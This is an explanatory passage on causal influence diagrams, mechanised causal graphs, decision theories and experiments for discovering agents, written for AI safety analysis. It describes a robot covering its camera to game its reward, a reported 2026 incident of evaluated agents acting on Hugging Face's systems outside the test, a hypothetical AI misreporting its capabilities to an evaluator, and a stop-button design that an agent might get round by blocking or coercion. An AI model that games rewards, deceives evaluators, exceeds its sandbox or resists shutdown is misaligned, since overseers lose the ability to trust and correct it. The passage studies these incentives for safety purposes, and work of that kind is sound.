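Some arrows exist only in certain circumstances. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that "causal diagrams struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". Suppose the robot can't reach the camera unless someone has left a chair under it, which happens one day in ten. On the other days, nothing the robot does affects T. The modeller can still draw an arrow from D to T, add a node for the chair with its own arrow into T, and write an equation in which covering works only if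 the chair is there. If the robot can see the chair, it covers the camera when the chair is there and cleans otherwise, for an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If it can't see the chair, trying to cover the camera has an expected reward of only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for cleaning, so it always cleans.

When the robot can see the chair, it has an incentive on T only on days when the chair is there. The formal definition can express this because it applies to an agent that has made a particular observation. But the graph includes the path every day. Drawing every arrow that might exist makes the graph overstate incentives, which is usually safer than understating them.

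This solution fails when an arrow can change direction. If the robot follows the dog on some days and the dog follows the robot on others, permanent arrows both ways would form a loop, which a CID doesn't allow. In a 2019 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues noted that decision trees and game trees are more flexible in such cases, though less compact. They suggested studying incentives in trees as future work.

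### The agent's diagram and the designer's

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues say that a CID describes an agent that "knows" its situation, either because its designers built it for that situation or because training prepared it. If the agent doesn't know its situation, the diagram that correctly describes the world may differ from the one that describes what the agent acts on. For example, the designers may not be sure whether covering the camera produces a reward, and the robot may be wrong about it too. A trained robot "believes" something, in the sense needed here, if it acts as if that thing were true.

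| Does covering work? | Does the robot believe that it works? | What the robot does | Reward it expects | Average reward it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Covers the camera | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Cleans | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | Covers the camera | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | Cleans | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot's choice depends only on what it believes, so an accurate diagram of the world is not enough to predict its behaviour. Designers who know that the reward program rejects pictures of cloth would expect the robot to clean, but they would be wrong if the robot hasn't learned this. Designers who never thought of the cloth, however, will predict correctly for as long as the robot hasn't discovered it either.

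An agent can also act on things that its designers never listed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating acted on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, outside the intended test environment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked. A diagram of the intended test might have had nodes for the task, one agent's actions, the result and the score. It would have lacked nodes for the state of Hugging Face's systems, any contact between the agents, and what the agents believed about the scorer.

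### Diagrams of beliefs

One way to represent such differences is to give each point of view its own diagram. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014; first published in 2008) links these diagrams in a network, so that one agent's model can contain models of how other agents see the situation. The links include probabilities when an agent is unsure which model another agent is using.

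Gal and Pfeffer's main example is a baseball game between teams managed by Alice and Bob. Alice's team is batting, and she can tell a runner to try to steal a base. Bob can order a pitch that makes a steal more likely to fail. In an ordinary influence diagram, each manager chooses the best response to the other, and when Alice's team is leading she orders a steal with probability 0.2. Gal and Pfeffer then add experts who publicly advise her to steal. Bob thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will just follow their advice, so he expects a steal with a probability of at least 0.7. The network contains one model in which Alice works out her best move and another in which she does as the experts suggest, so it keeps the best course of action separate from what people are likely to do. In another test, a program based on such a network outperformed the top entries in a rock-paper-scissors competition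 for computer programs, without advance information about their strategies.

These networks still require the agents to share a common prior, so their beliefs can differ only because they have different information. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this requirement for multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). In its framework, each agent can have its own view of which variables and arrows exist and of what the other agents believe.

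In their example, an AI system misunderstands a test. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports one or the other to a human evaluator. The evaluator can see the true level and wants to know whether the system is honest. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. However, it believes that she can't see the true level and is testing for dangerous capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities.

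The system expects to be deployed every time and to get 1, but the evaluator rejects it whenever its capabilities are high, so its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If it had understood the test, it would have told the truth and got 1. One of its mistakes is that its diagram lacks an arrow, the information link from its capabilities to the evaluator's decision. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome isn't an equilibrium of either the evaluator's diagram or the system's, so an analyst who used only one of them wouldn't predict it.

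No common prior could produce these beliefs. With a common prior, the prior probability of a situation must equal each agent's average probability for it across all the situations that might arise. The AI system always gives the evaluator's version of the test a probability of zero, so the prior would have to do the same, and the evaluator could then never believe it.

Without a common prior, the usual definition of equilibrium has a problem, because it allows the system to expect the evaluator to behave randomly in the test that the system thinks they are both taking. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a version that limits the number of levels of belief. At the deepest level, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed and finds its own best response. The analyst then works back up, level by level, until every agent in the real situation has a policy.

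The framework also includes a diagram of the true situation, but according to a footnote, it can instead represent the outside modeller's beliefs. On that reading, the designers' diagram is one more subjective view. This is useful when designers know that an agent may be mistaken or may have noticed something they are unsure about. It doesn't help with a variable they haven't thought of, because they have to write every diagram in the framework, including the ones they attribute to the agent.

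Designers who suspect that an arrow might exist can give it a probability. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a "causal Bayesian game" to represent uncertainty about a game's causal structure. In any such model, the agent's predicted behaviour can depend on whether it shares the designers' uncertainty. Suppose the robot's designers think there is a 10 per cent chance that covering the camera works. If the robot is equally uncertain, covering is worth 0.1 to it and it will clean. If it already knows whether covering works, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will cover the camera.

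### Separate diagrams for learning and planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams for one agent because a single CID would leave out some details. The "learning world" is the environment in which the agent acts and collects a record of what happens. A learning system uses this record to produce a function that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The "planning world" is a model inside the agent's computer that uses this function in place of the real environment. The agent finds the best policy for the planning world and then follows it in the learning world.

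Holtman observes that a learned function can match the environment perfectly in some toy worlds but generally not in a complex real one, so he requires only a good enough approximation. The cloth affects the robot's plans only if the learned function includes its effect, whether or not the designers listed the cloth as a variable.

Holtman also uses the difference between the two diagrams as a safety measure. In the learning world, pressing a stop button makes the agent inactive. In the planning world, people can press the button but the agent carries on, because he deliberately leaves out the arrow that would stop it. This omission would be an error in the designers' diagram, but in the agent's diagram it removes the agent's direct incentive to protect itself from the button.

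Holtman lists several ways this could still fail. An agent that planned to coerce people into helping it might first block access to the button to make its threats more effective. An error in the learned function might lead the agent to choose an action that looks good in the planning world but damages the stop mechanism in reality. A random action taken to learn could also damage the mechanism. He concludes that no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero.

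The method would be harder to apply to the covered camera. The stop button works by overriding the agent's policy, so the designers can leave it out of the planning world without changing the learned function. But a cloth's effect on the camera is part of the environment, so a robot whose camera had once been covered could learn that effect from its own record. The designers would then have to find the effect in the learned function before they could remove it.

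### Making room for change and surprise

If the modeller knows which relationships can change, the standard fix is to give each variable a separate node for every time step. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues do this for a reward function that the agent can modify, so that an action at one step can alter the rewards at later ones. Time steps also remove the loop between the robot and the dog, because each one's position can depend on the other's position at the previous step.

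A diagram with time steps can also show an agent creating a new opportunity for itself. Suppose the camera is out of reach, but the robot can spend one run pushing a chair under it. It earns nothing on that run, because the floor stays dirty, but from then on it can keep the camera covered and earn 1 per run. Over n runs, cleaning earns 0.8n on average and the chair plan earns n − 1. The chair plan therefore earns more when n is greater than 5. Over six runs, for example, it earns 5 and cleaning earns 4.8. A diagram of a single run would miss this, since the robot can't cover the camera within one run. The longer diagram shows it only if the modeller thought to include the chair and the cover.

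A modeller might allow for things nobody has thought of by adding a catch-all node for "everything else", with an arrow from the decision and arrows to the image and the reward. But this would remove most of the value of the path criterion, because there would always be a path from the decision through the new node to the reward, so an incentive on "everything else" would always be possible. The node also has no known equation, so nobody could calculate whether the robot would act on it.

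The node is still useful as a reminder that the designers have to show that nothing else the robot can do is worth more than 0.8, since the prediction that it will clean depends on this claim. They could make the claim more plausible by changing the room, for example by putting the camera behind glass, or by changing the program so that it gives no reward for an image in which it can't recognise the floor. Both changes are easier to justify for a robot vacuum cleaner than for a system with access to the internet.

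A third possibility is to replace the fixed list of variables with rules for kinds of objects. One rule might be that any opaque object between the camera and the floor changes the image. The model would then add the right arrows when a cloth, a balloon or a cardboard box appeared, even if the designers had never considered that object. Time-indexed diagrams already do something similar in a limited way. For example, Everitt and colleagues draw three steps of a repeating pattern to represent any number of steps.

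With such rules, the analyst no longer has a single graph to check. They would have to look for paths in every graph the rules could generate, or prove that none of them contains the path in question. The rules are also a fixed list. A rule about opaque objects would cover any opaque object the robot could put in front of the lens, but it wouldn't cover the robot editing the image file.

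## Mechanised causal graphs, which show how a policy responds to its world

Even a complete diagram of the cleaning robot would leave out how the robot's policy depends on the diagram's equations. One equation is the program that turns the camera image into a reward, and another describes how the brush acts on dirt. If the designers had written a different reward program before training, the robot would have learned to behave differently, but no arrow runs from the reward program to the robot's decision. A mechanised causal graph adds the equations as nodes, so it can show which of them the policy responds to.

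### Building the graph

The modeller starts with an ordinary causal graph, whose nodes are the object-level variables, and gives each variable exactly one new parent. This parent, called a mechanism variable, specifies how the variable depends on its other parents, so its value is an equation or a table of probabilities. A tilde marks a mechanism variable, so S̃ is the mechanism of S. For the robot, S̃ describes how cleaning affects the floor, Õ how the floor affects the image, and Ũ how the image determines the reward. D̃, the mechanism of the decision, is the robot's decision rule.

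The modeller then draws arrows among the mechanisms. An arrow runs from Ũ to D̃ if changing the reward program, with the other mechanisms held fixed, could change the decision rule that the robot adopts. It could in this case, because a robot trained with a program that gave a reward of 1 for an image with dirt and 0 for an image without would leave the floor alone. The robot would also leave the floor alone if the camera showed dirt only on clean floors, or if the floor came clean only when the robot did something other than brush it. S̃, Õ and Ũ therefore all have arrows into D̃. They have no arrows between them, because changing one doesn't change the others. Rewriting the reward program, for example, doesn't change how the brush works.

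*Discovering Agents* allows cycles among mechanisms but not among object-level variables. Cycles arise when agents respond to each other. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives an example adapted from the economist Michael Spence. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system has data on whether she went, but not on her temperament. A job increases her payoff by 5, and university reduces it by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The worker's best rule depends on whether the firm favours graduates, and the firm's best rule depends on who goes to university, so arrows run both ways between the two decision rules. The object-level graph has no cycle, because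 on any one occasion the worker chooses before the firm does.

A cycle of equations can have several solutions or none. Hammond and colleagues therefore give each decision rule a "rationality relation", which lists the rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. If every agent plays a best response to the others, the solutions are the game's Nash equilibria. The job market has three kinds of equilibrium, in which the worker's expected utility is 5, 4 and 3.5, so her expected utility has no single value unless the modeller has a reason to pick one equilibrium.

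The arrows also depend on what the modeller assumes about rationality, so two modellers could agree on every object-level arrow and still draw different mechanised graphs. The worker knows her own temperament, so the proportion of lazy workers should make no difference to what she plans to do if she is lazy. But if no worker is ever lazy, that part of her plan is never used, and any choice there counts as a best response. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the mechanism of temperament to the worker's decision rule if the modeller assumes only that agents best-respond, but not if agents must also choose well in situations that have zero probability.

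### Changes that an agent can and cannot adapt to

Suppose someone reverses the robot's reward program so that it rewards dirt. Doing this before training is an intervention on the mechanism Ũ, and the robot learns to leave the floor dirty and gets a reward of 1. Doing it in a single run after training is an intervention on the object-level variable U. The robot then cleans as usual, and its expected reward is only 0.2, the probability that cleaning fails. An ordinary SCM would represent both changes by replacing the same equation.

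Hammond and colleagues call these "pre-policy" and "post-policy" interventions, although the distinction depends on whether the agents know about the change when they choose their policies. In one equilibrium of the job market, every worker goes to university, the firm hires only graduates, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5. Suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university, regardless of temperament.

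| Does the firm know about the lottery? | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No | Graduates only | 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.75 |
| Yes | Everyone, because a degree now reveals nothing | 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 |

The same lottery halves the worker's expected utility in one case and raises it in the other.

Sometimes only some of the agents know about a change to the game. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to this case. They prove that a modeller can always order the changes, undoing some along the way if necessary, so that each agent chooses its policy when the game is in the state that agent knows about. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob normally both defect and serve two years each. The authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice.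 Cooperation is now one of Alice's reasonable choices. If she cooperates half the time while Bob still defects, their expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, although the only change to the game made one outcome more lenient.

Mishra and colleagues also show that an object-level change can add or remove arrows between mechanisms. If an outside authority sends every worker to university and the firm knows this, the firm's best hiring rule no longer depends on the worker's decision rule, and the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's disappears. A mechanised graph drawn for one set of object-level arrows may therefore be wrong after someone changes those arrows.

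### Where the idea came from

In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid gave each variable a parameter node. According to *Discovering Agents*, he acknowledged that these parameters could be linked but didn't study the links. In 2003 Koller and Milch drew a "relevance graph" for games, in which the nodes are the agents' decision rules and the arrows show which other rules matter when an agent chooses one. The graph had no nodes for the mechanisms of chance or utility variables, so it couldn't show a policy responding to a reward program.

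Hammond and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their mechanised games have a node for every mechanism, and the modeller can choose among several assumptions about rationality. Hammond and colleagues also interpret the arrows causally, so the modeller can ask what would follow from intervening on a mechanism. *Discovering Agents*, which used a version of the framework before the final paper appeared, removed the labels marking which nodes are decisions and utilities, so that an experimenter could try to infer them from the arrows.

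### Deriving the graph from repeated play

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ seems to point the wrong way, since the robot acts before it receives its reward. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* explains such arrows by deriving one from an ordinary sequence of events. The example is a bandit, a learning problem based on slot machines, in which a player repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a reward.

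1. Draw two rounds. The choice of arm X₁ affects the reward U₁, and in the next round X₂ affects U₂.
2. Add the mechanisms. X̃₁ and X̃₂ are the player's policies in the two rounds, and Ũ₁ and Ũ₂ are the machine's payout rules. The player learns from the first round, so arrows run from X₁ and U₁ to the second policy, X̃₂.
3. Marginalise the first round, which means removing X₁ and U₁ while keeping the influences that passed through them. The path Ũ₁ → U₁ → X̃₂ becomes a direct arrow, Ũ₁ → X̃₂.
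4. Merge the two policies into one node, X̃, and the two payout rules into another, Ũ. Observing X̃ now means observing the policy in the second round, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both.

The finished graph has the object-level arrow X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and the arrow Ũ → X̃. The last arrow summarises learning from earlier rewards, so it does not run backwards in time.

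The third step also connects X̃₁ to X̃₂ through X₁, because what the player tries affects what it learns. Merging X̃₁ and X̃₂ would turn this connection into an arrow from X̃ to itself. The definition doesn't allow such loops, so the finished graph must omit the arrow. The graph also has no arrows from object-level variables into mechanisms, which a modeller would need to represent an agent whose actions rewrite its own policy.

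The merging assumes that learning has converged. *Discovering Agents* proposes to measure a mechanism by observing many rounds after that point, and notes that an exact measurement would take infinitely many. Suppose the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the right arm with probability 0.4. A player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one that paid more, or the left one after a tie. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, only the right arm pays on its trial, and the player pulls the worse arm from then on. Two identical players at identical machines can therefore end up with different policies. The finished graph can include this difference as noise in X̃, but it can't show that luck in the opening rounds caused it.

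The merging also assumes that the payout rule is the same in every round. Suppose the two arms swap payout rates after each round. A player that ignores the round number averages 0.55 from either arm, although alternating between them correctly would earn 0.7. The single node Ũ can hold only one payout rule, and if the modeller fills it with the average, the graph shows no reason to prefer either arm. Adding a variable for odd and even rounds would fix this example. The problem is harder for a robot trained in one kind of home and used in another, because the designers may not know which differences between the homes to represent.

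### Mechanisms that are not independent

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about them. A standard example is the effect of altitude on temperature. Countries differ in how much of their land is high, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere, so a modeller can estimate the relationship in one country and use it in another.

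An arrow between mechanisms violates both parts of the assumption. Reversing the reward program changes the robot's decision rule, and anyone who sees the robot always clean can guess that cleaning is rewarded. According to *Discovering Agents*, the assumption fails for every agent's decision rule and for every mechanism that a decision rule responds to.

This matters because researchers rely on the assumption when they infer causal arrows from data, train systems on partly labelled examples, or build models meant to work in new conditions. Suppose an analyst observes that trained robots always clean and treats this as a fixed mechanism, like the effect of altitude. The analyst would predict that robots trained with the reversed reward program would average 0.2, but they would average 1. *Discovering Agents* mentions data about human societies and data from reinforcement learning training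 as likely places for such errors.

There are two ways to limit the problem. In the robot's graph, the floor, camera and reward mechanisms are still independent of one another, so an analyst who knew where the agent was could still apply the assumption to them. The paper proposes finding the arrows between mechanisms by experiment for this purpose. An analyst could also model the learning round by round. The way a bandit player updates its policy after a reward doesn't change when the payout rule does, so the learning process can serve as a stable mechanism. This requires a much larger graph and knowledge of how the agent learns.

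### A predictor that knows the decision rule

So far, the agent's decision rule has responded to its environment. The environment can also respond to the rule if something in it can read or predict the rule. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99 per cent of past cases has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

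In an ordinary influence diagram of Newcomb's problem, the decision D and the prediction P each have an arrow into the payoff U. No arrow runs from D to P, because the predictor has already acted, and none runs from P to D, because the player can't see the prediction. P therefore has a fixed probability m of being favourable. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000m and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is. The diagram can't represent the 99 per cent figure, which is how often the prediction matches the choice.

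A mechanised graph can show that the prediction depends on the player's decision rule, with an arrow from the rule D̃ to the prediction's mechanism P̃ and another from P̃ to P. If her rule is "take one box", the $1,000,000 is there with probability 0.99, and she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If her rule is "take both", the $1,000,000 is there with probability 0.01, and she expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

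| What the calculation sets | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The action, in the ordinary diagram | $1,000,000m | $1,000,000m + $1,000 |
| The action, when the predictor has read a one-box rule | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The action, when the predictor has read a two-box rule | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| The decision rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Even with the new arrow, the better choice depends on whether we intervene on D or D̃. An intervention on D replaces the action but leaves the decision rule and the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is still better by $1,000. An intervention on D̃ changes both the action and the prediction, so the one-box rule is better by $979,000. It would be better with any predictor that was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

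A programmer whose robot will face such a predictor is choosing a decision rule, so the last row of the table applies. An evolution strategy would also favour the one-box rule, because it compares whole policies. The action rows apply to an agent that takes its own rule as given and considers only what its present action will cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already questioned whether a causal graph that represents the action as a single node can identify the best action. Separating the action from the rule behind it partly addresses this doubt, although the modeller still has to decide which of the two the agent is choosing.

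### Telling decision theories apart

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this choice of node to classify theories of rational decision. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action and calculates E[U | do(D = d), observations]. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence and calculates E[U | D = d, observations]. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence of a one-box rule and therefore of a full box, so an evidential agent takes one box without supposing that its action affects the past. Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule and calculates E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. This formula has no term for observations because the agent chooses its rule as if it hadn't yet seen anything. Such theories are called "updateless".

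The property matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million. A player who sees the million and takes it into account compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so her expected winnings before the game are only $11,000. A player who could commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million was there would expect $990,010. An updateless agent behaves as if it had made that commitment.

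The mechanised graph also shows why the predictor's condition needs careful wording. If the predictor simply forecast the agent's action, the agent could take one box exactly when the million was missing, and every forecast would be wrong. The prediction and the action would depend on each other, forming a cycle, which is forbidden among object-level variables. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the decision rule.

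Their third test is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, like the two robots that have to share a charger. The arrows depend on what it means to intervene on the program's policy. If the intervention alters only one robot's copy, the other robot is unaffected, and hogging the charger is the better choice. If it alters what the source code does wherever it runs, an arrow connects the two robots' policies, and sharing is better. MacDermott and colleagues call this dependence between the policies "logical" causation. Functional decision theory uses logical causation, while causal decision theory uses physical causation.

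| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but using observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

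The theories differ in the evidence an agent would need to apply them. Evidential theory only requires observing what similar agents do and receive. Causal theory requires an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee, and its updateless version requires one that assigns decision rules. Functional theory relies on logical interventions, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out by experiment what such an intervention would do. This is a serious gap in a causal graph, because interventions define what its arrows mean. The researchers suggest that updateless evidential theory, which doesn't need logical interventions, is probably an adequate substitute for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems.

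Such an analysis could give different results from the usual one. The standard test for an instrumental control incentive varies the action, as causal decision theory does, so it finds no incentive on the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If we vary the decision rule instead, an agent that selects its rule can gain through the prediction. A player who kept the one-box rule but faced the prediction that a two-box rule would have produced would expect $10,000 instead of $990,000. MacDermott and colleagues expect that mechanised graphs will let researchers study incentives this way, but their paper doesn't supply a replacement for the path criterion.

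## Algorithms for discovering agents by experiment

Whoever drew the mechanised graphs of the robot and the job market already knew which variables were decisions and which were utilities. *Discovering Agents* gives a way to recover those labels by experiment. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and infers from which others respond which variables are decisions, which utilities each decision serves and how many agents there are.

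The method uses a definition that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, their summary of the paper for general readers. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

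Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed a formal test based only on a system's actual behaviour. It counts a system as an agent if naming an objective describes that behaviour more briefly than listing its actions. *Discovering Agents* objects that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has a policy that is already too short to compress. It also objects that the rock might pass the test, because observation shows that the rock fits the pipe, but it takes an experiment to show whether the rock would adapt.

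### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its new position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

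A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it reaches the right-hand square and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For a mouse that chooses left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
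|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other is below.

The experimenter has six variables: the object-level variables D, X and U, and their mechanisms D̃, X̃ and Ũ. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ holds the value of p, and Ũ holds the value of q. As with the robot's reward program, a change to a mechanism lasts long enough for the mouse to adapt, while a change to an object-level variable, such as carrying the mouse to the left-hand square, affects only one trial.

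### Finding the arrows

The experimenter begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable except W and V, then changes W and compares the probabilities for V. There is an arrow from W to V if these probabilities differ between any two values of W, under any setting of the remaining variables.

Fixing the other variables removes indirect effects. The mouse's choice normally affects whether it gets the cheese. But if the experimenter always puts the mouse on the right-hand square, its choice makes no difference, so no arrow runs directly from D to U.

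To test for an arrow from Ũ to D̃, the experimenter keeps p at 0.75, lets the mouse learn with q at 0.9, and then lets it learn again with q at 0.1. The mouse's rule changes from "go right" to "go left", so the arrow exists. Keeping q at 0.9 and lowering p to 0.25 also reverses the rule, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃ too. The six variables form 30 ordered pairs, seven of which have arrows: D → X, X → U, the arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two arrows into the mouse's rule.

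One contrast is enough to show that an arrow exists, but the experimenter has to try every setting to show that it doesn't, because a badly chosen contrast can miss it. If the experimenter fixes p at 0.5, the mouse does equally well in both directions and has no reason to respond to any change in q. If p is 0.75 and q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so the mouse keeps going right.

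The algorithm also checks that the finished graph has the form of a mechanised graph, and reports an error if it doesn't. The check would fail if an object-level variable affected a mechanism, for example if something the mouse did in one trial changed its rule.

### Cutting a variable off from its effects

The mouse's rule responds both to where the cheese is and to how slippery the ice is, although the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way to get it. The algorithm separates the two by labelling some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

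- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any of its children.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when V no longer affects any of its children.

The experimenter cuts a variable off from its children by changing each child's mechanism so that the child no longer depends on its object-level parents. The paper calls such a change a structural mechanism intervention.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism, Ũ → D̃, is terminal. U has no children to cut off, so the mouse responds to q as before. Next, the experimenter cuts D off from X by installing a conveyor belt that always carries the mouse to the right-hand square. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9, or 0.1 after the change in q, whatever it chooses. It can't gain by changing its rule, so it stops responding to q.

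The arrow from the slip mechanism, X̃ → D̃, is not terminal, because it disappears when the experimenter cuts X off from U by giving the mouse cheese half the time, wherever the mouse is. Either choice then gets the cheese with probability 0.5 for every value of p. The mouse's position mattered only because it affected whether the mouse got cheese, so the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice.

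The condition on V's children excludes responses that don't depend on V's effects. Suppose the machine that places the cheese also controls a lamp through a wire, so that a change in q changes how often the lamp is on. The lamp's mechanism then responds to Ũ even though the lamp affects nothing, so the arrow isn't terminal.

### From arrows to agents

The next algorithm converts the labelled graph into a game graph, which is an influence diagram that marks each agent's decisions and utilities. It applies three rules:

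1. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism.
2. A variable is a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.
3. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects their mechanisms, ignoring the arrows' direction.

The algorithm labels all the other variables as chance nodes and removes the mechanisms. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. The resulting graph is D → X → U, with one agent.

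In the earlier example of the worker and the firm, the same rules find two agents. The worker cares about the firm's payoffs only because they affect whom the firm hires. When the experimenter fixes the hiring rule and changes the firm's payoffs, the worker doesn't respond, so no arrow runs from the firm's utility mechanism to the worker's rule. Each decision has a terminal arrow from its own utility, and no terminal arrow connects one agent's decision and utility to the other's.

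A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, deriving a mechanised graph from a game graph. It uses Koller and Milch's test for which decision rules matter to each other. To decide whether the mechanism of V should have an arrow into the rule for D, the algorithm adds an imaginary extra parent to V. It then checks whether the graph allows this parent to carry information about the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observed. If so, it draws the arrow. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another.

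In the mouse's diagram, an extra parent of X or of U could affect the chance of getting the cheese, so the mechanisms of both variables have arrows into the mouse's rule. Only the arrow from Ũ is terminal. The experiments produced the same graph. A modeller can use the translation to check a diagram before running any experiments, because the translated graph shows which changes the system should respond to if the diagram is right.

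### What the theorems guarantee

*Discovering Agents* proves that, for any system that meets five assumptions, the experiments and the three rules produce the correct game graph. It also proves that translating such a game graph into a mechanised graph and back gives the original. The same holds for translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back, provided that every mechanism with an incoming arrow has at least one incoming terminal arrow. The lamp doesn't meet this condition. A game graph can't represent the wire, so it is missing after the two translations.

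The first proof makes each decision as consequential as possible. For the mouse, the experimenter would remove the ice and always put the cheese on the right, so that the mouse's choice fully determines its reward. The mouse goes right, and moving the cheese to the left must then reverse its choice, which reveals the arrow.

In plain words, the five assumptions are:

1. If directed paths connect a group of decisions and utilities, they all belong to one agent. Every such group has at least one decision and one utility, and no agent's decisions and utilities are split between groups.
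2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent responds with a policy that is optimal in every situation, including those that never arise.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

The fifth assumption is easy to meet in a simulation, where one line of code can make the cheese always appear on the side the mouse avoids. It is much harder to meet outside a simulation because nobody can, for example, make a reader's opinions depend on recommended articles in any way they like.

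The third assumption matters because the tests deliberately make the agent indifferent. Suppose a mouse on the conveyor belt still heads for the side that smells of cheese, even though its choice has no effect. Its rule then changes with q even after the experimenter has cut D off from X. The algorithm removes the terminal label, and the mouse no longer counts as an agent, although its reason for wanting the cheese hasn't changed.

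The fourth assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. A mechanism with an incoming terminal arrow responds only when its variable has effects, much as a purposeful system would. Under this assumption, anything that behaves like this is a decision. If a system without a purpose could behave the same way, the algorithm would report an agent where there was none.

The second assumption requires agents both to know about the changes and to respond well to them. In the prisoner's dilemma described by Mishra and colleagues, the authorities tell only Alice about the more lenient rule. An experimenter who changed Bob's sentences without telling him would see no response and might conclude that Bob didn't care how long he spent in prison.

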